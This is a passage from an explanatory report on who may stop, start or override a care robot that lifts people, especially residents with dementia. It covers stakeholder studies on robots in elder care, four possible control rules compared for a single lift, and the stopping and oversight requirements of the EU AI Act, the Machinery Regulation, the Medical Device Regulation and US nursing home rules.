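These limits apply even when a relative gives permission. In England, a daughter with a power of attorney may authorise restraint only if it meets similar conditions of necessity and proportionality. If the restrictions together amount to a deprivation of liberty, a care home needs authorisation from the local authority. If the person lives in her own home, the restrictions would normally need approval from the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity.

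In Germany, section 1831 of the Civil Code requires a court's approval before an institution deprives someone of her liberty regularly or for a long period, whether by mechanical devices, medication or other means. In an emergency, staff can act first, but somebody must then seek approval without delay. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012 that bed rails and a belt could require approval even though the resident's son, who held a power of attorney, had agreed to them. A robot that blocks a resident's door every night would seem to need approval too. One short forced lift probably would not, but the criminal law on coercion and bodily harm would still protect the resident.

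### Whom people in care would put in charge

Professional caregivers tend to want caregivers in charge. In 2021, Stegner and Mutlu studied seven of them, all women, at one senior living facility in the Midwestern United States. They observed the women at work and interviewed five, using pictures of robots because none had experience with a real one. All but one wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One suggested that a nurse manager should set the robot's priorities, but that the robot should respond to caregivers' needs during a shift.

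Building on this, Stegner and Mutlu develop a ranked system in which a "super user" sets the robot's schedule and other caregivers can adjust it as needed. If a resident's request did not fit her care plan, for example if she had diabetes and asked for sweets, the robot would refer it to a caregiver. This could work for fetching things, because sweets can wait, but it is much less suitable when a resident refuses while being lifted. Stegner and Mutlu acknowledge that they did not ask residents or relatives. They also cite a trial in which relatives of people with cognitive impairments wanted to set up and control the robot themselves, so the hierarchy researchers propose may depend largely on whom they interview.

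The ACCOMPANY project consulted a broader group of 123 people: 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 38 professionals. They took part in 21 focus groups in the UK, France and the Netherlands, reported in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015). Most came from the project's existing user panels, so they may have been unusually interested in robots. The story of Marie and her glass of water came from the same project, and probably from the same focus groups, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

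Another story was about Louis, who is 75, plays poker online and falls regularly. He does not let his robot tell his family about the falls. After one fall, he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to give him extra care. His family wants to reprogram the robot to report falls and block the poker.

Draper and colleagues found strong support among the older people for letting users run their own lives. A French participant said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". But many also wanted the robot to call for help after a serious fall, whatever Louis had told it, though they did not agree on a threshold. They accepted that he could try to get up by himself, but were uncomfortable with a robot that would leave him on the floor indefinitely. Draper and colleagues conclude that older people should negotiate control of the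 robot with their carers, and that others may sometimes outweigh their wishes.

These older people were mostly thinking of users with capacity. Several pointed out that the characters were of "sound mind" or did not have dementia, and the project had designed its robot for people without significant cognitive impairment. Their support for a user's "no" is therefore weak evidence of what they would want for someone with dementia.

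Participants also noticed that those who decide for Louis might have something to gain. Some professionals suspected that his family wanted to protect their inheritance. Some older people thought the family had a legitimate interest, because his children might have to deal with his debts. Similarly, if a care home bought the robot to save staff time, a nurse interpreting a confused woman's "no" may be under pressure to treat it as a "yes". Article 12's safeguard against conflicts of interest is relevant here, and the home could at least have someone from outside the shift review repeated refusals.

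Louis's daughters-in-law had also taken away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Participants largely thought the women should have consulted a doctor or another professional first. Some wanted his sons to handle such matters instead, even though the daughters-in-law were also looking after him. These participants' reasons included the blood relationship and the belief that he would listen to his sons. English and German law give neither sons nor daughters-in-law automatic authority. A robot programmed with this family ranking would give a son who visits twice a year more authority than a daughter-in-law who comes every day.

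Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. That makes sense for someone recovering from a stroke, who may regain her independence if she exercises. The argument is weaker for someone with advanced dementia, who may never recover the abilities that the limits were meant to protect.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* also found that safety concerns limited support for autonomy. Researchers questioned 23 people at one Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The participants agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but one caregiver said that some residents could not judge danger and should not walk back to their rooms alone. The researchers suggest that the robot first negotiate with such a resident,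 then accept her decision and notify staff. This is better than blocking her way, but it protects her only if a staff member is free to come.

The same paper describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which professionals disagreed about filming an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were more inclined to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers saw observation as part of their duty. But the two groups made similar decisions about someone who ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine. A care home cannot assume that all its staff will interpret a refusal the same way.

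*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* reports a larger survey of 298 people with professional experience in, or links to, health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The participants, recruited online, watched videos of four kinds of robot. On a seven-point ethical scale, a robot that helps patients into bed averaged 5.8 in the US group and 6.1 in the Mexico and Chile group, while robots that help patients walk averaged 6.2 and 6.5. Many participants doubted that robots belonged on psychiatric or children's wards, because patients there might not understand what a robot is and might be frightened or get hurt.

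Participants often called for human oversight. That supports giving staff a stop button but does not settle whether staff should be able to make the robot continue when a patient resists.

Who owns the robot can also influence people's answers. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should bring the drink or the junk food at least sometimes if the patient owned the robot, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Respondents were evenly split when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

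This evidence is weak because people chose whether to take part and answered questions about imaginary patients. It also concerned orders to fetch something, not refusals. Still, a family that pays for a robot may expect more control than the family should have, so the home should explain the limits before the robot arrives.

None of these studies focused on people who lack capacity, and none observed staff and relatives disagreeing over a robot that was holding someone. They can help a home anticipate what people will want but not determine which rule would work best.

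### Four rules for one lift

Suppose the woman in the lifting example has dementia. A nurse has started the transfer because the woman has a pressure sore and needs to get out of bed. Halfway up, the woman says "no, no" and pushes at the robot's arm. Her visiting daughter, who holds a power of attorney, tells the nurse to carry on, saying her mother always does this. The table compares four possible rules.

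| Rule | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The care recipient always prevails | Lowers her and stays off until she agrees | She may refuse every day while the sore gets worse |
| Anyone present may stop it, but only some people may start or resume | Lowers her and waits for an authorised person | A visitor can interrupt her care repeatedly |
| A ranked list, with the nurse above the daughter and the resident last | Continues if the nurse tells it to | Her refusal fails exactly when the nurse is wrong |
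| Different holders for different tasks | Depends on what she is refusing | Nobody may know that in time |

The simplest rule is that the care recipient always prevails, and it suits a capable adult. For this woman, it would make "no, no" a settled refusal of the whole transfer, although she may only be objecting to the robot's grip. The rule also fails if she wants to continue while her foot is caught in the bed frame, because the nurse must be able to stop the robot. She should be able to block a lift but not to cancel someone else's stop.

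*Anyone may stop, only some may start* avoids that problem. Suppose the woman, her daughter and the nurse each fail to stop a dangerous lift 30% of the time, and each stops 5% of safe lifts unnecessarily. If only the nurse can stop the robot, 30% of dangerous lifts continue. If all three can, and they act independently, this falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Unnecessary stops rise from 5% of safe lifts to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 14%. These figures are invented, and the gain would probably be smaller in practice because people often wait for each other to act. But an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of only a few minutes, while failing to stop a dangerous lift can break the woman's arm.

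This rule needs to limit how long a bystander's stop lasts. If the daughter disliked robots and stopped every lift, her mother might spend the day in bed. Her stop should therefore bring the robot to a safe state and make the nurse look again, but should not in itself forbid another attempt. As her mother's attorney, she could also refuse the robot if that were in her mother's best interests, and the nurse could then use the hoist.

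A ranked list of people works well for timetables, such as when two care workers want the robot at eight o'clock. But during a lift, the list puts the person who can feel the robot's grip at the bottom. Moving the daughter to the top would not help, since she also wants the lift to continue. A list can also fail because the person at the top is absent or has misunderstood what is happening. If staff use one, it should rank only commands to start or continue, and no one should be able to use their rank to cancel a stop.

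*Different holders for different tasks* fits the legal idea that a person can have capacity for some decisions and not others. The woman could decide whether the robot enters her room and when she gets up, as long as she understands those choices. The nurse could decide whether a lift is medically safe, and the daughter could make decisions about the robot's recordings if her mother cannot. But many tasks raise both medical and personal questions. Getting the woman out of bed is partly a medical matter because of her sore, and partly a personal one because the room is cold and people are watching. Staff and family can settle who decides at a meeting, but the robot has no way to work it out while it is holding a woman who is struggling.

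The most workable rule is probably that anyone present may stop the robot, while the task determines who may start or resume it. In this case, the robot lowers the woman onto the bed. The nurse checks her arms, legs and skin, asks in a few short words what is wrong, and perhaps asks the daughter to wait outside. Ten minutes later, the nurse offers the robot again, or the hoist. If the woman goes along with either, the transfer can continue, because the nurse can reasonably believe that it is in her best interests. If she resists again, neither the nurse's rank nor the daughter's power of attorney is enough to restart the robot. Someone would have to show that the conditions for restraint are met, and for most transfers another hour in bed would do less harm than forcing the move.

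If the daughter and the nurse still disagree the next day, the robot should stay off while they discuss it with a doctor, as long as there is another safe way to move her. In England, the Court of Protection can settle the dispute if they cannot. In Germany, the guardianship court supervises guardians and can appoint a guardian to oversee someone who holds a power of attorney.

The hardest case is a woman who fights the robot, the hoist and every care worker while her sore becomes dangerous. She is refusing to be moved at all, not just by the robot, and staff may eventually have to move her against her will. They should use whichever method frightens and hurts her least. If that is the robot, someone she knows should stay beside her throughout the lift, with a hand on the stop button.

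## What product safety law and standards require

A nurse can use a stop button only if the manufacturer has put one within her reach. Product safety law determines what a manufacturer must build into a robot before selling it. In the European Union, the main laws for care robots are the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Medical Device Regulation. These laws overlap. The EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery in July 2026, so older guides are often out of date.

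### When a care robot is high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies most of its duties only to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6, a robot's software can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its intended purpose.

Under the Act's rule on products, AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product before sale. If the manufacturer may certify a robot without such a body, the robot is not high-risk under this rule, however dangerous it is.

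The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. A learned policy that controls a robot lifting people clearly does, because the robot could drop someone if the policy failed. A medication reminder is harder to classify, since the manufacturer may call it a convenience but a missed dose of insulin can kill.

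The rule on uses applies to those listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and exam marking. Few of them concern care, but emotion recognition is on the list. A companion robot that infers from a resident's voice that she is sad could therefore be high-risk, unless its manufacturer can show that it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, so watching a resident's face for signs of pain does not in itself make a lifting robot high-risk.

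The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The earlier date matters for the companion robot that recognises sadness, and the later one for most other care robots.

Even then, many robots will be exempt, because a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A medical robot launched in July 2028 could therefore reach residents for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which might help residents of council-run homes.

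### What Articles 14 and 26 ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the Act's rules on *human oversight*, its term for measures that let people monitor a high-risk system and intervene in it. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who have this task must be able to:

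- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter most for a robot that lifts people. A button that stopped the robot but left someone hanging in the air would probably not satisfy Article 14. The requirement on over-reliance is weaker, because the supplier only has to help people stay aware that they may rely too much on the robot. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who suspected that the robot's schedule was wrong often said they would follow it anyway.

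The supplier may build the oversight measures into the robot or specify some for its customer to carry out. Built-in measures are compulsory only "when technically feasible". A supplier could therefore meet part of its duty by writing in the manual that staff must watch every transfer, which could put a carer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A care home using a high-risk robot would have to follow the instructions, monitor how the robot works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it had reason to think the robot was dangerous, it would have to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It would also have to tell its workers and their representatives before introducing the robot.

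Most importantly, the home would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night carer would need permission to stop the robot even if that upset the schedule. Arguably she would also need few enough other duties to be able to answer its alerts, and leaving her alone with eight lifting robots would probably not count as adequate support.

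The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a daughter who uses a robot to care for her mother at home is not a deployer and does not have these duties. A home-care company that brings the same robot into the home is a deployer.

### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

Most robots are machinery in law. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, along with medical devices and toys. High-risk AI in Section A products has to meet both the Act's requirements and those of the product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. Articles 14 and 26 therefore no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, says the move was a way to exclude the Act's technical obligations.

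The requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add rules on high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. The rules have to apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for AI in medical devices, but the Commission still has to write them.

The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which makes sense because the Machinery Regulation covers the companies that make and sell machines, not those that use them. From 2028, EU law should require a manufacturer to make human oversight of a high-risk lifting robot possible, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation will require the care home to appoint a trained person to carry it out. Separate EU rules require employers to train staff to use work equipment safely, but those rules exist to protect the carer,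 not the resident.

The move has another odd result, which legislators can hardly have intended. Article 4 of the AI Act requires organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Read literally, the exclusion removes this duty for high-risk AI in machinery but keeps it for AI that is not high-risk. A care home would then have to help its staff understand a robot that tells jokes, but not one that lifts people.

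### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a stop

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers stopping in far more detail than the AI Act does. Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop commands must take priority over start commands.

Most machines also need at least one emergency stop device. It must be clearly visible, quickly accessible and ready at all times, in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. For a robot holding a woman in mid-air, lowering her onto the bed would be such a movement. The law therefore lets a manufacturer build an emergency stop that also brings the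 robot to a safe state.

The Machinery Regulation also covers the danger of a robot dropping someone. Loads must not fall freely or sink dangerously, even if the power fails or the operator stops working the controls. Stopping the motors as fast as possible would therefore not excuse a manufacturer whose robot dropped a person.

A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not stop the machine any sooner or because it could not trigger the special measures needed. For a lifting robot, the argument that stopping in mid-air helps nobody seems weak, because the emergency stop could start a controlled descent.

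When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Together these requirements come close to the rule that anyone present may stop the robot but only some people may start it. They do not specify who may start it, although the manufacturer must, where necessary, prevent unauthorised use of the controls on a mobile machine.

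The rules on lifting could cause robot makers more trouble. The operator must normally control a lifting movement with a hold-to-run device, which works only while somebody keeps it pressed. The manufacturer may replace it with automatic stops at preset positions if there is no risk of a collision. Manufacturers will find it hard to meet that condition with a robot that carries a person between a bed frame and a wheelchair. Until they can show that they meet it, the safest reading is that a care worker must hold the control for the whole transfer, as with many ordinary hoists. The care home would then lose much of the saving in staff time.

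If the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement fully, the Regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as it can. This helps a company whose robot cannot yet recognise every form of distress, but it is unlikely to excuse leaving out a hold-to-run control, since such controls are cheap and common.

### Robots that learn

The Regulation sets some requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which change how they act by learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include dangers that could arise as the machine develops in the intended way. The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings during learning if this could create a danger.

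These limits would help with the problem of consent to a robot that learns. A manufacturer would have to define what its lifting robot may do, and a home could use the same definition when asking for a resident's consent. But the limits concern safety, so the robot could still learn a safe new grip that the resident found humiliating.

If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. The data serves only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law. This rule does not entitle an injured resident to see the data, though she may obtain evidence through a court under the new Product Liability Directive.

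The Machinery Regulation also has ergonomics requirements that suit care unusually well. Where relevant, a learning machine must respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movements. A robot that kept lifting a woman while she struggled or cried would hardly be responding appropriately. The machine must also communicate what it is about to do and why, but only to "operators", the people who run, adjust, clean or repair it. A resident being lifted is an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone, so on a strict reading the robot has to explain the lift to the care worker but not to the resident.

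Manufacturers must also avoid creating monitoring work that demands long periods of concentration. This requirement addresses part of Bainbridge's criticism of automation. A manufacturer would have difficulty meeting it if its safety case relied on a carer watching 80 uneventful transfers a day.

According to a European Parliament summary, six categories of machinery always need an assessment by an independent body. Two of these could include care robots: safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Machines count as high-risk under the AI Act's rule on products only if they need independent assessment, so these categories also determine which machines the Commission's new AI requirements will cover.

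Many robots may fall outside both the independent assessment and the high-risk rules. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is uncertain whether the term covers a policy like AIREC's if the manufacturer fixes it before sale. The machine learning must also perform a safety function, so a manufacturer that gives this job to a simple, separate circuit, which is good engineering practice, may avoid both requirements. This is defensible if the circuit can prevent every serious injury, but much less so for a lifting robot, because a stop circuit cannot choose a grip that does not hurt.

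### Robots that somebody supervises from a distance

The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work with all its essential safety functions in operation and without an operator constantly interacting with it. Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function* that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use it only to start the machine, stop it, or send it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that need attention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

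A night carer with a tablet could be such a supervisor. She would need a complete and accurate picture of what the robot was doing, so the message "resistance detected" would not be enough. The rule does not limit how many robots she may supervise, but the machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever she orders. This division is sensible because people take time to notice a problem and react.

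An employee who steers a home robot's arms from another building does more than a supervisor is allowed to do. He is operating the robot by remote control, which is subject to different requirements. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the operator loses control of it or if it receives no confirming signal within a set time. The law therefore requires these machines to use the regular signal that engineers already use for remote operators.

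An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, protected area or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles. A robot in a bedroom cannot be fenced off from people, so it needs the detection devices. If those devices rely on software that continues to learn, the robot probably also needs an independent assessment.

### When a care robot is a medical device

Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The manufacturer's claims therefore matter more than what the machine looks like. A robot sold to move people who cannot walk is likely to be a medical device, while the same robot sold to lift laundry is not.

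If a robot is a medical device, its manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and assessing evidence that the device is safe and works in people. The manufacturer must monitor the device's performance after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. If lay people will use the device, it must suit their skills and circumstances. The clinical evaluation is probably the best existing legal means of obtaining the measurements that research lacks, such as how often staff stop a dangerous transfer in time, although the Regulation does not specifically require that figure.

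A medical robot must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones. The machinery rules on emergency stops and falling loads are more specific, so they should still apply to a lifting robot. Conversely, the Machinery Regulation does not apply to a risk that a more specific EU law already covers.

Unlike machinery, medical devices stayed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to a medical robot with high-risk AI from 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, but the Omnibus did not do so.

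### What a standard does in law

Standards are voluntary technical documents, mostly written by committees of engineers. A *harmonised* standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows it, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard may still sell its robot, but it has to show by other means that the robot is safe enough.

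ISO 13482, from 2014, is the main standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that fetch things, robots that physically assist people, for example by supporting their movements, and robots that carry people from place to place. It expressly excludes medical devices, so it may not cover a lifting robot for disabled people. ISO has drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots in general. A new edition will give no presumption of conformity in the EU until the Official Journal lists its European version.

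ISO 13850 (2015) covers emergency stops on all kinds of machinery. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override the machine's other functions and use stop category 0 or 1. The device must be within reach of the operator and others who may need it. This helps care recipients, because a person in the robot's arms is at least as likely as anyone to need the button. But the manufacturer decides where to put the devices based on its risk assessment, and it could conclude that only a care worker beside the bed needs to be able to reach one.

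European versions of ISO 13482, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, which defines the stop categories, became harmonised standards under the 2006 directive. They must be listed again to have the same effect under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May 2026 to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Following the existing standards therefore remains good evidence of careful design, even where it no longer creates a legal presumption.

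Until there are machinery standards for high-risk AI, the Omnibus lets machinery manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. But late standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

### Three robots

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to three robots. The result for each robot depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, so changing the sales brochure could change the result.

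| Robot | Main EU rules | Who must be able to stop it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer lift, from bed to wheelchair | Medical Device Regulation, plus the more specific machinery requirements | The care worker operating it and, as a general rule, the person being lifted | Whether that person agreed to the lift; how many robots one carer may supervise |
| Companion that gives medication reminders | Rules for machinery or radio equipment; AI Act duties for high-risk systems if it recognises emotions or advises on treatment | If high-risk, the person whom the home assigns to oversight; otherwise, whoever operates it | Whether the resident may silence it or forbid it to report her |
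| General home humanoid | Machinery Regulation, unless it counts as a household appliance | Whoever operates it, on the spot or remotely | The wishes of people who live with it but do not operate it |

*The transfer lift* is the most dangerous of the three, but its AI may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. EU guidance on medical devices puts powered patient hoists in class I, the lowest risk class, and software that drives a device takes the class of that device. Manufacturers of ordinary class I devices certify them without an independent body. If a lifting robot counts as a hoist, it therefore fails the second condition of the Act's rule on products, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. An authority might well decide that a robot that chooses its own grip differs too much from an ordinary hoist. Until one does, manufacturers have a plausible argument for class I.

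The machinery requirements on stopping, holding loads and hold-to-run controls would still protect the resident. But no rule in the AI Act would require the robot to be overseen by a trained person with enough authority and time. National law can fill part of this gap. In Germany, for example, a separate ordinance allows only people with suitable training or experience to operate medical devices.

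*The companion* can do much less physical harm but may face stricter AI rules. If it only repeats a schedule a nurse entered, it is probably not a medical device, and the AI Act mainly requires its maker to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. If it reads a resident's blood pressure and advises her whether to take a tablet, it is probably a medical device in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment. Its AI would then be high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 the home would have to appoint someone to oversee it. If it infers her mood from her face or voice, the home could have that duty from 2 December 2027.

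Oversight would not necessarily protect the resident's choices. The person in charge could override the companion's advice or switch the robot off, but the resident might want, for example, to keep the reminders and stop the robot telling her son that she had skipped a dose. Product safety law does not decide whether she can insist on this. Data protection law may help her, particularly if the home has no good reason to share the information.

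*The home humanoid* is the hardest to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. According to the Regulation's preamble, a washing machine with Wi-Fi falls under this exclusion. It is less clear whether a humanoid does. Treating it as machinery seems the better reading, because it can walk around, pick up heavy objects and fall on someone, and the machinery rules address these kinds of danger.

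If authorities treated the robot as an appliance, its manufacturer would still have to make it safe, but the detailed rules on emergency stops and supervision would not apply. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would fill some of the gaps for consumers, but it requires safety in general terms and does not specify who must be able to stop a robot.

As machinery, the humanoid needs a stop that does not create new dangers. A two-legged robot may fall when it loses power and could injure the person who pressed the button, so it would have to sit down or brace itself before the power is cut. The manufacturer must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, families short of help will probably ask a strong home robot to lift a grandmother, even if the manual forbids it. A warning alone may not be enough, because the Regulation requires manufacturers to design the machine to prevent abnormal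 use that would be dangerous.

The humanoid's owner has no duties under Article 26 if he uses it privately, and he may have had no training beyond a video. The manufacturer must give him safety information. His wife may have dementia and dislike the robot, but nobody has to ask whether she agrees to its use.

### Is there a right to veto in any of this?

None of these laws gives a care recipient a consent veto. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to decide not to use it. A resident could have this power only if the care home assigned her that task. Article 26 requires a home to tell people when it uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make or help make decisions about them, but it does not require the home to accept their refusal.

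The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring an operational override in its rules on lifting people. As a general rule, people in the *carrier*, the part of the machine that supports them during the lift, must have controls for moving up and down, and these must override every other control of the same movement except the emergency stop. If a robot's arms count as a carrier, the person being lifted should be able to lower themselves even while a care worker is pressing "up".

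This provision gives the person in the machine priority over the person beside it. The rule is not limited to workers, and its definition of a carrier fits a robot's arms quite well, although the drafters were probably thinking of work platforms, where the person being lifted is a trained worker with free hands.

The rule's exceptions could still deny her most of its benefit. The rule applies only "where safety requirements do not impose other solutions", and a manufacturer might claim that a confused resident could hurt herself with the controls. Even if that justified withholding the "up" button, it would be a poor reason to withhold a button that lowers her slowly onto the bed. The rule also does not require an alternative for someone who cannot press the control because her arms are pinned.

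Another rule applies when people cannot be kept out of a machine's danger zone. The machine must warn them before it starts, and they must have time to leave or to prevent it from starting. A woman who cannot get out of bed would have to be able to prevent the start. For mobile machinery, the rule applies only when the machine reverses, so it could help someone using a lift fixed to the ceiling but would rarely help against a robot on wheels.

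Even the rule on carriers only places a duty on the manufacturer and doesn't give the resident a personal right against the care home. If the control is missing, she can complain to the authority that supervises products, which may order the manufacturer to act. If she is injured, the missing control may help her prove a defect. But a home that fits the control and then lifts her against her will has not broken the Machinery Regulation. Her right to refuse comes from the law on consent and, if she lacks capacity, from safeguards in capacity law.

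### Nursing homes in the United States

The United States also separates the safety of the machine from the resident's right to refuse it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates patient lifts as medical devices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, mains-powered lifts are in class II, the middle risk class, and battery-powered lifts are in class I. Manufacturers can normally sell both without submitting them to the agency first, unless a device uses fundamentally different technology from existing lifts. A robot that holds people in its arms and chooses its own movements might well meet that condition, and the agency would then review it before sale. Under the equivalent European rule, using fundamentally different technology does not trigger such a review for class I devices.

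Federal rules give residents the right to refuse or discontinue treatment in nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Residents also have the right to be told in advance about the risks and benefits of proposed care and about alternatives, and to choose the option they prefer. The rules do not mention robots or guarantee that a home can offer every alternative. But they bind the home itself, so a resident who prefers a hoist to a robot can rely on them, and inspectors check whether homes comply.

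EU law has no similar rule for care homes, because member states organise care themselves. The Machinery Regulation allows them to set requirements that protect people while machines are in use, as long as these do not lead to changes in the machine that conflict with the Regulation. A member state could therefore require homes to ask each resident before a robot lifts them, to appoint a trained person for every shift, and to keep another way of moving anyone who refuses.
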